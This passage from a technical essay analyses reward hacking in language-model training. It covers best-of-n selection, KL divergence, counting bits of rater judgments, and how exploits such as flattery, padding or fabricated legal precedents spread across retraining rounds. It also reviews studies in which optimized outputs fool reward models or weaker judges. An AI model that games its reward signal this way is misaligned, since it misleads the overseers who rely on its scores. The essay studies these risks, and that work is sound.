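Later measurements on ordinary outputs agree with the light-tailed result. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sampled 5,000 continuations of each of two partly written solutions to a competition problem and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. This lets them predict the expected best score for a large n from a small sample. They fit a normal curve to the top scores, then estimate the best score as the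 fitted mean plus the fitted standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A developer could use the same method to estimate how much a larger n would raise the score, provided the sample hasn't missed a rare exploit.

Deliberate attacks can produce a fatter upper tail of scores than ordinary sampling does. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds*, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small model to find strings of tokens that another Skywork reward model overrates, including strings that make no sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly fatter than that of a normal curve. A penalty on the Rényi divergence of order 4 reduced the effect. Such strings rarely appear in ordinary samples, so a light tail in those samples doesn't rule them out.

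Tails also vary widely between prompts, as Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* by estimating them separately for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. However, they rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to 1. No bounded score can have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense. Hsu and colleagues recommend cautious selection for prompts with many near-maximum scores and more aggressive selection where high scores are rare.

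*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Zhou had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou then estimated the *tail index* of these scores, which is about zero when a tail falls exponentially and positive when it falls like a power of x. It is 0.5 for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. The raw scores gave values from 0.9 to 1.2, which would suggest extremely heavy tails, but the values were this high because the scores piled up at their upper limit of 1. When Zhou converted each probability s to ln(s/(1−s)), which has no upper limit, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0.

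Small samples were misleading too. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

Zhou's conversion doesn't change the ranking of the texts, so best-of-n picks the same winner whichever scale is used. The same ranking can still seem to have a heavy tail on one scale and a light one on another.

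### Raters and bounded rating scales

None of these tests measured the errors of human raters. A rating from 0 to 100 can't be wrong by more than 100 points, so the errors can't have a heavy tail, at least on that scale.

For bounded scores, Mroueh's bound holds with σ replaced by half the width of the scale. On a 100-point scale, best-of-two can raise the average rating by at most 31 points, whatever the distribution of ratings. Mroueh also covers the case where every rating error is small. If no rating is more than 5 points from the memo's true worth, the gain in true worth differs from the gain in ratings by at most 2.5 points for two candidates and 9.2 points for 64.

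A bounded scale also makes a KL penalty safer. The optimal policy multiplies any output's probability by at most e^(R/β), where R is the width of the scale. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 1, a one-in-a-million exploit that scored 14 grew to about 55% of the outputs. If the developer caps scores at 4.16, the factor is at most 64, the same limit as for best-of-64, and the exploit's share is about one in 15,600. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

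But a limited rating scale doesn't limit the harm a memo can do. A memo that misstates a minor date and one that misses the deadline for an appeal may both earn 95 points from a rater who notices neither mistake, though the second may cost the client millions. Suppose the losses from memos, in thousands of dollars, follow the Pareto distribution above. If losses are unrelated to what raters like, the winner of 64 costs $2,000 on average, the same as any other memo. If the memos raters like best are also the most costly, the winner costs about $14,200. Removing the 100-point limit would change neither figure, as long as the ranking stayed the same.

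For a rater who only picks a favourite, the tail of the scores is therefore the wrong thing to measure. The expected harm of the winner is

∫ n·u^(n−1) · h(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

where h(u) is the average harm of outputs at rank u in the rater's ordering. With 64 candidates, 96% of winners come from the top 5% of the ordering, so nearly everything depends on the harm done by the outputs raters like best. If those outputs are safer than average, selection reduces harm even when losses have a heavy tail. If raters reward the confident tone that often goes with serious mistakes, selection increases it.

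A coarse scale gives some protection when many outputs share the top mark. If a tenth of all memos get full marks and the developer breaks ties at random, the expected loss can rise at most tenfold, as with a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%. But the rater can't single out the best memo in that tenth.

Cutting off scores at a fixed limit can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. Profits and losses in finance have heavy tails, and a trader whose reward is cut off has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one if both are past the limit. Similarly, a model that writes legal advice would have no more reason to avoid a missed deadline than a clumsy sentence if both received the lowest possible rating.

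To learn how heavy the tail of the real errors is, a developer would have to record what happened after people used the outputs, such as what each memo cost the client. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indexes takes at least 1,570 extreme cases from each group. If the extreme cases are the worst 5%, the developer would have to follow about 31,400 memos per group, and some legal mistakes take years to discover.

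## Adding up judgments across a training run

A training run uses thousands or millions of judgments. A developer can total them by counting the information the run receives from its raters, or by measuring how far the trained model's typical output has moved from the base distribution. The first total is usually enormous and the second is usually small. If a developer reports "100,000 bits of selection" without specifying which total, readers learn very little about how common an exploit could become.

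### Information received

If each judgment picks one of n options, a training run receives at most log2 n bits times the number of judgments. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an AI company's study of how many parameters a model needs to adjust in fine-tuning, makes a similar calculation for reinforcement learning. In one run, a model attempted each of about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times. At one bit per attempt, it received at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That is about 5.3 million attempts, and so at most about 5.3 million bits at the same rate.

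The length of the answers doesn't affect the sum. The model wrote each answer itself, so only the score gives it information about what the grader rewards. Thinking Machines also stress that the sum is an upper limit, since a model that always fails learns nothing.

The limit is loose even for a model that sometimes succeeds, because attempts at the same problem overlap. If a problem has one correct answer, 32 scores can show at most which of 32 different answers is right, or that none of them is. These 33 possibilities amount to at most 5.04 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for the whole mathematics run.

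Automatic checks supplied the rewards in both runs, with no human rater. Human judgments are scarcer. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' length test made 300 pairwise choices, which supply at most 300 bits. A company that collects 100,000 pairwise choices receives at most 100,000 bits. If its raters pick the better of two memos 70% of the time, each choice gives 0.12 bits about which memo is better, or about 12,000 bits in total.

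The total for any one quirk is even smaller. If a developer initially thinks it equally likely that raters like or dislike padding, all 100,000 choices together can provide at most one bit of information about which is true, though that may be enough for training to exploit the preference.

### Distance moved

The KL divergence between the trained model and the original measures how far training has moved the model. Hilton and Gao typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning, or about 14 bits. This is far below the information totals, mainly because most judgments concern different requests.

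Suppose 1% of a model's memos are exploits, and a rater chooses between two memos for each of 100 unrelated requests. The chance that all 100 chosen memos are exploits can grow by a factor of 2^100, so the bits add up across the whole set. But the chance that any one chosen memo is an exploit can at most double, from 1% to 2%. A client who receives one memo has reason to care about the second figure.

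The same is true of 100,000 pairwise choices on separate requests, provided that an unchanged model writes all the candidates. If an exploit's rate is one in a million, the 100,000 winners contain an average of at most 0.2 exploits. If the developer then trains the model to reproduce the distribution of winners, no exploit's rate more than doubles. (A developer who uses the choices to train a reward model can select much harder with the same data.)

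However, a small amount of information can move a model a long way. A developer could take a single choice between two 2,000-token memos and train the model until it repeats the winner word for word. The choice supplied at most one bit. But if the winner carried 3 bits per token, its original probability was 2^−6,000, so the model has moved by 6,000 bits. Nearly all of those bits reflect which memos happened to be sampled. Before the sampling, the chance that the model would end up repeating an exploit was at most 2p, where p is the exploit's original rate.

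### When bits compound

The twofold limit no longer applies when the developer retrains the model and draws new candidates from it. Suppose the model learns to reproduce its best-of-n winners exactly in each round, and an exploit wins whenever one is present.

After one round, the share of winners that are not exploits is (1−p)^n, as with any single choice among n independent candidates. Each further round raises the share to the power n again, so it is (1−p)^(n²) after two rounds and (1−p)^(n^k) after k rounds.

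The exploit's rate after k rounds is therefore

1 − (1−p)^(n^k)

With four candidates and an exploit that starts at one in a million, the rate grows as follows.

| Rounds | Sum of the ceilings (bits) | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.10% |
| 8 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 9 | 18 | 23% |
| 10 | 20 | 65% |
| 11 | 22 | 98.5% |

Twenty bits applied in sequence can thus turn a one-in-a-million exploit into the model's usual behaviour, while 100,000 bits applied side by side can at most double its rate. The growth is also easy to miss, because an audit of 300 memos after the fifth round would probably find no exploits, even though most memos would contain one five rounds later.

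If raters rank outputs consistently, ten rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one choice among 4^10, or about 1.05 million, candidates from the original model. A developer who caps n at four for safety can therefore still reach the selection pressure the cap was meant to prevent. With the Pareto error distribution, whose mean is 2, selecting on error alone raises the average error to 3.7 after one round and to about 1,800 after ten.

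A developer who resets the reference model after each round of training and adds up the KL divergences will report about half of the true movement. Each round of best-of-4 moves the model by 0.92 bits relative to the previous round, which adds up to 9.2 bits over ten rounds, but the KL divergence between the final model and the original is 18.6 bits. The totals differ because each round's figure is an average over that round's winners, many of which rank only moderately high, while the outputs that survive all ten rounds gained nearly the full two bits almost every time.

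Real training usually compounds more slowly than the formula implies. If each round moves the model only a tenth of the way toward the winners' distribution, a rare exploit grows by a factor of 1.3 per round instead of 4, or about 14-fold in ten rounds. A quirk also spreads slowly if raters only mildly prefer it. Suppose a padded memo beats an unpadded one 60% of the time in pairwise choices. While padding is rare, its share grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, and ten rounds take it from 5% to 25%, a fivefold increase that is well short of what ten bits permit.

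The formula also assumes that selection changes every output's probability by exactly the predicted amount, however rare the output. With 1,000 judgments per round, raters see only 4,000 candidates in the first round, which have a 0.4% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit. If the exploit doesn't appear, training can't reinforce it directly. It can still become more likely if the winners share some feature with it, such as a habit of citing very convenient cases. The exploit also has to carry over between requests. A model that learns to invent precedents in contract memos does no harm in tax memos unless it invents them there too.

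### When the same raters judge every round

Repeated rounds create a separate risk if the same people judge all of them. Each round's candidates depend on the panel's earlier choices, so the model may come to fit that panel's peculiarities. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the equivalent problem in statistics, where an analyst asks many questions of one dataset and chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

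Their measure is *max-information*. For a dataset S and a result Y computed from it, this is

I_∞(S;Y) = log2 max P(S=s | Y=y) / P(S=s)

where the maximum is over all datasets s and results y. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which learning a result can raise the probability of any dataset. Mutual information is the average of the same log-ratio. If the max-information is k bits, any bad event that involves both the data and the result is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the result had nothing to do with the data. The *approximate* version allows an exception of probability β:

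P(bad event) ≤ 2^k · P(bad event if the data and result were unrelated) + β

Dwork and colleagues prove that approximate max-information adds over adaptive rounds. If round i has at most k_i bits with exception β_i, regardless of earlier results, then the whole sequence has at most Σk_i bits with exception Σβ_i.

They also explain why mutual information would not be good enough. One bit of mutual information can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to as much as 2.5%, while one bit of max-information can raise it to at most two in a million. A limit on KL divergence is a poor guard against rare exploits for the same reason.

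For choices among a few options, Dwork and colleagues give a simpler bound. If an analysis has M possible results, and each result taken on its own would be misleading with probability at most δ, the actual result is misleading with probability at most Mδ. J pairwise votes have 2^J possible records, so each vote doubles the bound.

Suppose a panel of 1,000 people, drawn at random from a large pool, votes on pairs of memos, and the developer learns nothing else about the panel. For any memo fixed in advance, the chance that the panel's average rating would exceed the pool's by 10 points out of 100 is at most e^(−20), or about one in 485 million. After 20 votes, the chance that the model's final memo is overrated by that much is at most 0.2%. After 29 votes, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the chance.

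The theorem therefore lets a developer add log2 n for every choice the same panel makes, even when later candidates depend on earlier choices. But covering 1,000 pairwise votes at the same accuracy would require a panel of about 35,000 members just to bring the bound below 100%.

A developer can make the guarantee cover more checks by getting less information from the panel. Dwork and colleagues propose using held-out data mainly to confirm results obtained elsewhere. If nearly every check passes, the record of checks can be described in few bits. Suppose a held-out panel checks up to 1,000 results and the developer stops for good after the fifth failure. There are then about 8.3 trillion possible records of which checks failed, so a record takes 43 bits instead of 1,000, and about 1,500 raters are enough to bring the bound below 100%. Like Russo and Zou's bound, this approach doesn't detect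 a quirk that the whole pool shares.

### Plans that need 33 bits

These sums give an upper limit on what selection can do. Whether selection reaches that limit depends on whether raters' choices reward partial progress. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post that paraphrases a conversation about AI risk, argues that most possible plans for achieving something very hard, such as curing cancer, involve gaining resources in ways that conflict with human values. According to the post, goal-directed behaviour takes few bits to specify, while human values take many.

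In a forum exchange, two commenters disagreed about whether training on human judgments could find acceptable plans that need 33 bits of selection, which turn up about once in 8.6 billion attempts. The sceptic thought approval would be too rare to learn from. If each plan took 10 hours to evaluate, the developer would wait about 100,000 years for the first approved example even at a rate of one in 100 million (26.6 bits), and nearly ten million years at 33 bits.

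The other commenter replied that raters can compare plans that all fail. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by picking whichever of two attempts looked more like one, even before any attempt succeeded, and the robot improved from there. Raters could also mark which part of a plan is unacceptable. This commenter considered 33 bits far too low and guessed that the requirement was probably between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. But they saw no reason why a method that could supply 100 bits should then hit a fundamental obstacle.

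The sceptic accepted that ranking helps but doubted that it helps enough. Some problems offer no partial progress. Reversing a hash function, for example, means finding an input that produces a given scrambled output, and a near miss looks no better than a random guess. Building a self-driving car that never crashes is also hard, even though crashes are easy to recognize.

The number of judgments needed depends heavily on whether raters reward partial progress. Suppose a plan has 33 parts, each with an even chance of being sound. A fully sound plan then appears once in 8.6 billion attempts, and if raters approve only fully sound plans, the sceptic's arithmetic applies. Suppose instead that raters always prefer the plan with more sound parts, and that after each round the model gets each part right as often as the winning plans did. The average number of sound parts rises from 16.5 to about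 18.1 after one round of pairwise choices, and after about 14 rounds nearly nine plans in ten are fully sound. At 1,000 choices per round, raters would evaluate 28,000 plans in 280,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 140 people.

Exploits differ in the same way. Selection can build up a flattering memo gradually, because each flattering sentence earns a little more approval. If a fabricated precedent works only when every detail is right, selection can't favor it until a complete version appears.

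### Selection with and without recombination

In the plan example, 14 rounds of pairwise choice lead to an output that was originally one in 2^33, even though the ceilings for those rounds add up to only 14 bits. The ceilings still hold for the winners in each round, but not for the trained model, because it recombines parts of the winners instead of copying them whole. It can therefore produce a plan better than any that a rater has seen.

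Biologists have faced the same problem when calculating how fast natural selection can add information to a genome. Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* repeats an old argument that if two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation. In a 1999 analysis, the physicist David MacKay compared such counts with actual gains in fitness. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population gains at most about one good site per generation if variation comes from mutation alone, but it can gain on the order of the square root of G good sites if parents also recombine their genes.

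To see where the difference comes from, suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, half of them good on average. If the sites vary independently, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 40 more good sites than the whole population. When the survivors recombine, their offspring keep most of that gain and vary again, so selection can produce another gain in the next generation. Nearly all the sites become good within a few hundred generations. Gaining one good site per generation would take at least 5,000 generations.

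Keeping the fitter half of a population applies one bit of selection per survivor, so the simple count gives 300 bits over 300 generations. Yet a genome with all 10,000 sites good originally had a probability of 1 in 2^10,000, which corresponds to 10,000 bits. The selection choices supply enough information to account for this, because specifying which 1,000 of 2,000 survive takes nearly 2,000 bits, or about 600,000 bits over 300 generations.

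MacKay's result depends on each good site adding to fitness independently. A 1995 paper had put the speed limit at a small fraction of a bit per generation, and its author has objected that no real organism works the way MacKay assumes, so the earlier limit stands. However, an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction failed to match the simple limit derived in that post. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik prove a general bound on the information gained per generation. They find that selection accumulates information most efficiently, with the least variation in fitness per bit, when it acts weakly on each site.

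In judging a memo, raters apply something like weak pressure on many features at once. A language model can also combine features of different winning memos, such as the flattering opening of one and the padded analysis of another. How much this speeds up training depends on how independently the features work. Legal reasoning is harder to recombine because two arguments that are each persuasive may contradict each other in the same memo, while flattery and padding fit into almost any memo. If that difference is general, recombination would spread quirks faster than sound reasoning, but this is a conjecture that MacKay's model doesn't test.

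### An accounting rule

How a developer should total the bits depends on what the total is supposed to limit.

| What the developer wants to limit | How to total the judgments |
|---|---|
| An exploit's rate among winners from one unchanged model | Average n over the judgments, then take log2 |
| An exploit's rate after several rounds of retraining on winners | Add the rounds' figures |
| How closely the model can fit one panel's peculiarities | Add log2 n for every choice the panel made |
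| How far the model has moved on a typical output | Measure KL divergence from the original model directly |

In the first row, the developer has to average the numbers of candidates, not the bits. If half the judgments are between two candidates and half are among 64, the average n is 33, and an exploit can become at most 33 times as common among the winners. Averaging one bit and six bits gives 3.5 bits, which would wrongly suggest a limit of about 11 times.

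Suppose a developer runs three rounds of 20,000 judgments each, with two, four and then eight candidates per judgment, and the model reproduces its winners after each round. Each judgment supplies at most one bit in the first round, two in the second and three in the third, for a total of at most 120,000 bits. The per-judgment limits add up to six bits across the rounds, so the final rate of any exploit is at most 64 times the original, the same as for a single choice among 64. If one panel made all the judgments, the limit on fitting that panel is 120,000 bits, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Using new raters in each round would help little, since the limit for each panel would still be at least 20,000 bits.

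To do these sums, a developer would have to log which version of the model wrote each candidate, how many candidates were drawn, and how many the rater saw. The last two numbers differ when a program discards some candidates before the rater chooses. In that case, the limit on exploits depends on the number drawn, while the limit on what the choice reveals about the rater depends on the number seen. The developer should also log who the rater was, which winners went into training, and how many times they were reused. The developer also has to keep the original model to measure the total movement.

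Adding up the ceilings from each round gives a useful limit for only a few rounds. If an exploit starts at a rate of one in a million, the sum stops limiting it after ten rounds with four candidates each, or four rounds with 64. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch, so each step counts as a round. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps had each been a choice among 16 answers, the ceilings would have added up to 41,600 bits, which limits nothing. The sum also doesn't limit a model that recombines its winners. In both cases, the developer has to measure the exploit's rate in the current model at regular intervals and use the ceiling only for the selection applied since the last measurement.

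## Optimizing against a learned model of the raters

At ten minutes per memo, a rater would need 10,000 hours to find the best of 60,000 memos. A reward model can score all of them, and the candidates for the next request, without further human judgments. The number of candidates that raters compare then no longer limits how hard a developer can select.

If one memo in a million is an exploit, raters comparing pairs of memos will pick an exploit at most twice in a million judgments. If the developer trains a reward model on 100,000 of these choices and uses it to pick the best of 60,000 memos, the limit rises to about 6%, 30,000 times as high. So the n in the np bound has to be the number of candidates the reward model scores.

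The totals in bits also differ. The raters' 100,000 choices carry at most 100,000 bits. If the reward model then picks the best of 60,000 memos for each of a million requests, the ceilings add up to 15.9 million bits. The second total can be larger because it limits how far selection can move the outputs, which takes no further information from people. The reward model's choices depend on the raters only through the labels, so all million choices together can reveal at most 100,000 bits about the raters.

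### Learned quirks and the reward model's own errors

A reward model can overrate a memo because raters would overrate it too, or because it predicts the raters wrongly. If raters like padding, an accurate reward model learns that quirk and gives padded memos high scores. If the better memos in the training pairs happened to cite appeal courts more often, the reward model may make an error of its own and give a high score to a memo that cites forty irrelevant appeals, which any rater would reject.

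A reward model can't learn more about a panel's quirks than the labels contain. This limit is weak in practice, because one bit is enough to record that raters like padding. It doesn't apply to the reward model's own errors, which also depend on its starting weights and on which kinds of output are missing from the training pairs.

A reward model trained on no labels gives arbitrary scores that contain no information about the raters, yet picking the best of 60,000 memos by those scores still moves the output distribution by about 10 nats. Training on more labels gives the model more information about the raters and usually reduces its errors, so a developer who tried to keep the information count low would probably make the errors worse.

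Fresh raters can detect the reward model's own errors, because they will reject memos it wrongly scores highly, but they can't detect quirks they share with the original raters.

### A larger model in place of people

Hilton and Gao's rule of thumb for OpenAI, that true quality starts to fall after about 10 nats of reinforcement learning, gives only the point where quality peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then measured the whole curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Using human raters would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language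 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The design isolates the proxy's errors. The gold model's preferences count as correct by definition, so the experiment cannot reveal rater quirks. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

The best-of-n results didn't require new samples at each n. Given N scored answers to a request, the answer ranked k-th from the bottom is the best in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) batches of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's gold score by its share of the batches gives the average gold score for every n up to N.

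In both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold scores fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

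Differentiating the curves shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). It loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, so its decline is more gradual, if the curve holds that far.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A penalty on KL divergence had roughly the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

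If the proxy's error were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, the gold score would never fall, so the decline means at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as very long ones. They didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that are.

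### Later tests of the curves

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Newer experiments mostly reproduce the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not always the decline, and the location of the peak varies greatly.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a standard reward model with two modified ones in a best-of-n test with up to 405 candidates. The standard model gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores of the three, but those answers received the lowest gold scores.

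*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used much smaller models, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 or 160 million in the proxies. In the first round of training, the gold score collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. That is 20 times Hilton and Gao's figure of 10 nats, so their figure is not a general safety limit.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write out a verdict instead of a number. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes for short stories, served as the gold standard. Some of the proxy judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of story pairs. But language models trained against the verdict-only judges reached the higher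 peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not have caused this result.

The result shows that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand. Those pairs don't include the unusual outputs that training will produce. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was a better training signal than a later version with 82.3%.

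Raychev and colleagues also found a possible exception to Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models of two sizes. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, a language model with 4 billion parameters peaked after about 320 training steps and one with 8 billion after about 130. The larger model may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but training steps don't measure KL divergence. Under verdict-only judges, larger models reached higher gold ratings.

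Even a high gold rating can be misleading. In one of the best verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A different judge model compared the two kinds of training on 80 pairs of stories and chose the verdict-only version in 42, about half.

### How many labels a given KL divergence needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and moves the model by at most K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

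σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. The proof combines two limits:

1. The part with K is the square-root bound for normally distributed scores.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. In the model, responses have independent qualities, so the labels say nothing about any others. The developer can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and the best of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

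The table gives the limit in the most favourable case, where every response is relevant to every request.

| Comparisons (M) | KL divergence the labels can support (nats) | The same in bits | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 14.3 | 4.5σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 4.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 5.4σ |

Doubling the number of labels therefore supports about one more bit of useful movement in the outputs. A set of 100,000 pairwise choices may contain 100,000 bits about the raters, but in this model it supports moving the outputs by only 17.6 bits. Moving them further does not improve true quality and exposes them more to the reward model's errors.

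Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score over values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, plain ln M explained 99.0% and M itself explained 57.1%. The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

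Treating the qualities as independent is a drastic simplification, because a reward model can apply what it learns from one memo to similar ones. The experiments also fitted the constants freely, so they support the shape of the curve but not the numbers in the table.

### Why equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal exploitation

Hilton and Gao warned that "not all nats are equal", and best-of-n achieves an unusually high win rate for its KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate that any method can reach at each KL divergence. The optimal rule multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where c sets the strength of selection. At 0.19 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-two, the optimal rule wins 67.6% of comparisons with an unselected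 output, and best-of-two wins 66.7%. The difference is even smaller for larger n.

This win rate uses the same score as the selection. If the score comes from a reward model, best-of-n is nearly optimal at raising that score, including any part of it that comes from the model's errors.

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score both rose and later fell at larger KL divergences. Each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence is unrelated to the score. Suppose a memo has 20 places where the original model was equally likely to write "but" or "however", and the trained model always writes "but". This harmless change adds 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, of KL divergence.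 If one memo in eight originally opened with flattery and now all of them do, that adds only 3 bits, so a developer who looked only at KL divergence would worry more about the harmless change.

The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, then peaked at a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is suitable for comparing runs of the same method but not different methods.

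Gui and colleagues point out a practical problem. Developers have to estimate a trained model's KL divergence from samples, and a model trained under a penalty on that estimate may exploit its inaccuracies. In the paper's experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. Developers would want to notice such changes, since raters often favour longer answers. A model trained to imitate best-of-eight directly reached a high win rate with little change in length, while other training methods changed length much more for a similar win rate.

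### Choosing softly when the score is imperfect

Best-of-n always takes the top-scoring candidate, even if its lead is tiny or its score is wrong. *Soft best-of-n* draws one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the candidate's score. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses when the softer rule is safer.

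For scores between 0 and R, they prove that its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−βR)) )

With 64 candidates, scores from 0 to 1 and β = 2, this is 2.75 bits instead of 6. The same expression limits how much more common selection can make any single output. No candidate's chance of selection can exceed 1/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−βR)), so an exploit can become at most 6.7 times as common, compared with 64 times under the hard choice.

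Their main results concern *regret*, the difference between the true quality of the best possible output and the average true quality of the selected one. In the version of the paper with full proofs, Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n by the sum of three terms:

- √ε_β · (√C_1 + √C_2), the cost of errors in the score
- 2R · √(½ · ln(1 + (C_1 − 1)/n)), the cost of having only n candidates
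- (ln C_2)/β, the cost of choosing softly

C_1 is one divided by the base probability of the outputs that the reward model scores highest, and C_2 is the same quantity for the outputs that are truly best. The error measure ε_β is a weighted average of the squared errors. At β = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error on any output. Hard best-of-n has no softness penalty, but its bound depends on that largest error, however rare it is.

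Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on one output in a million and right on all others, and C_1 and C_2 are both 100. With a very large n, the bound for the hard choice is 10, which is uninformative because the bounded quantity can't exceed 1. With β = 20, the soft bound is 0.28, of which 0.23 comes from the softness of the choice.

If the score is perfect, the hard choice has the smaller upper bound on regret. Otherwise, the softer rule has the smaller bound whenever it reduces the error term by more than its softness adds to the bound. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee smaller regret, and the bounds are useless when the best outputs are rare. If those outputs appear once in a million attempts, √C_2 is 1,000, and a typical error of just 0.001 makes the bound at least 1.

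Aminian and colleagues ran a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model, using another language model's judgments as ground truth. With a weak reward model, hard best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

### Persuasive answers at three bits

A general language model can also serve as the judge without being trained on raters' choices for the task. In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used one to study *debate*, a method in which one model proposes an answer, another may criticize it and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Developers might train models to win such debates on questions that people can't easily check. The group used questions with known answers to test whether winning answers are more likely to be correct.

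Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers and criticisms, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The researchers selected the answer the judge rated most convincing out of n, where n ranged from 1 to 20. The main results covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

Without a critic, as n rose on the programming questions, the judge accepted the selected answers more often, but fewer of them were correct. On the puzzles, both acceptance and accuracy rose, with accuracy improving by about 20 percentage points. Choosing the best of 20 has a ceiling of 4.3 bits and a KL divergence of about 3 bits, far below the 14 bits in Hilton and Gao's rule of thumb. Sonnet usually or often got the questions wrong, so even small batches contained many wrong answers, and little selection was enough to find ones that exploited the judge.

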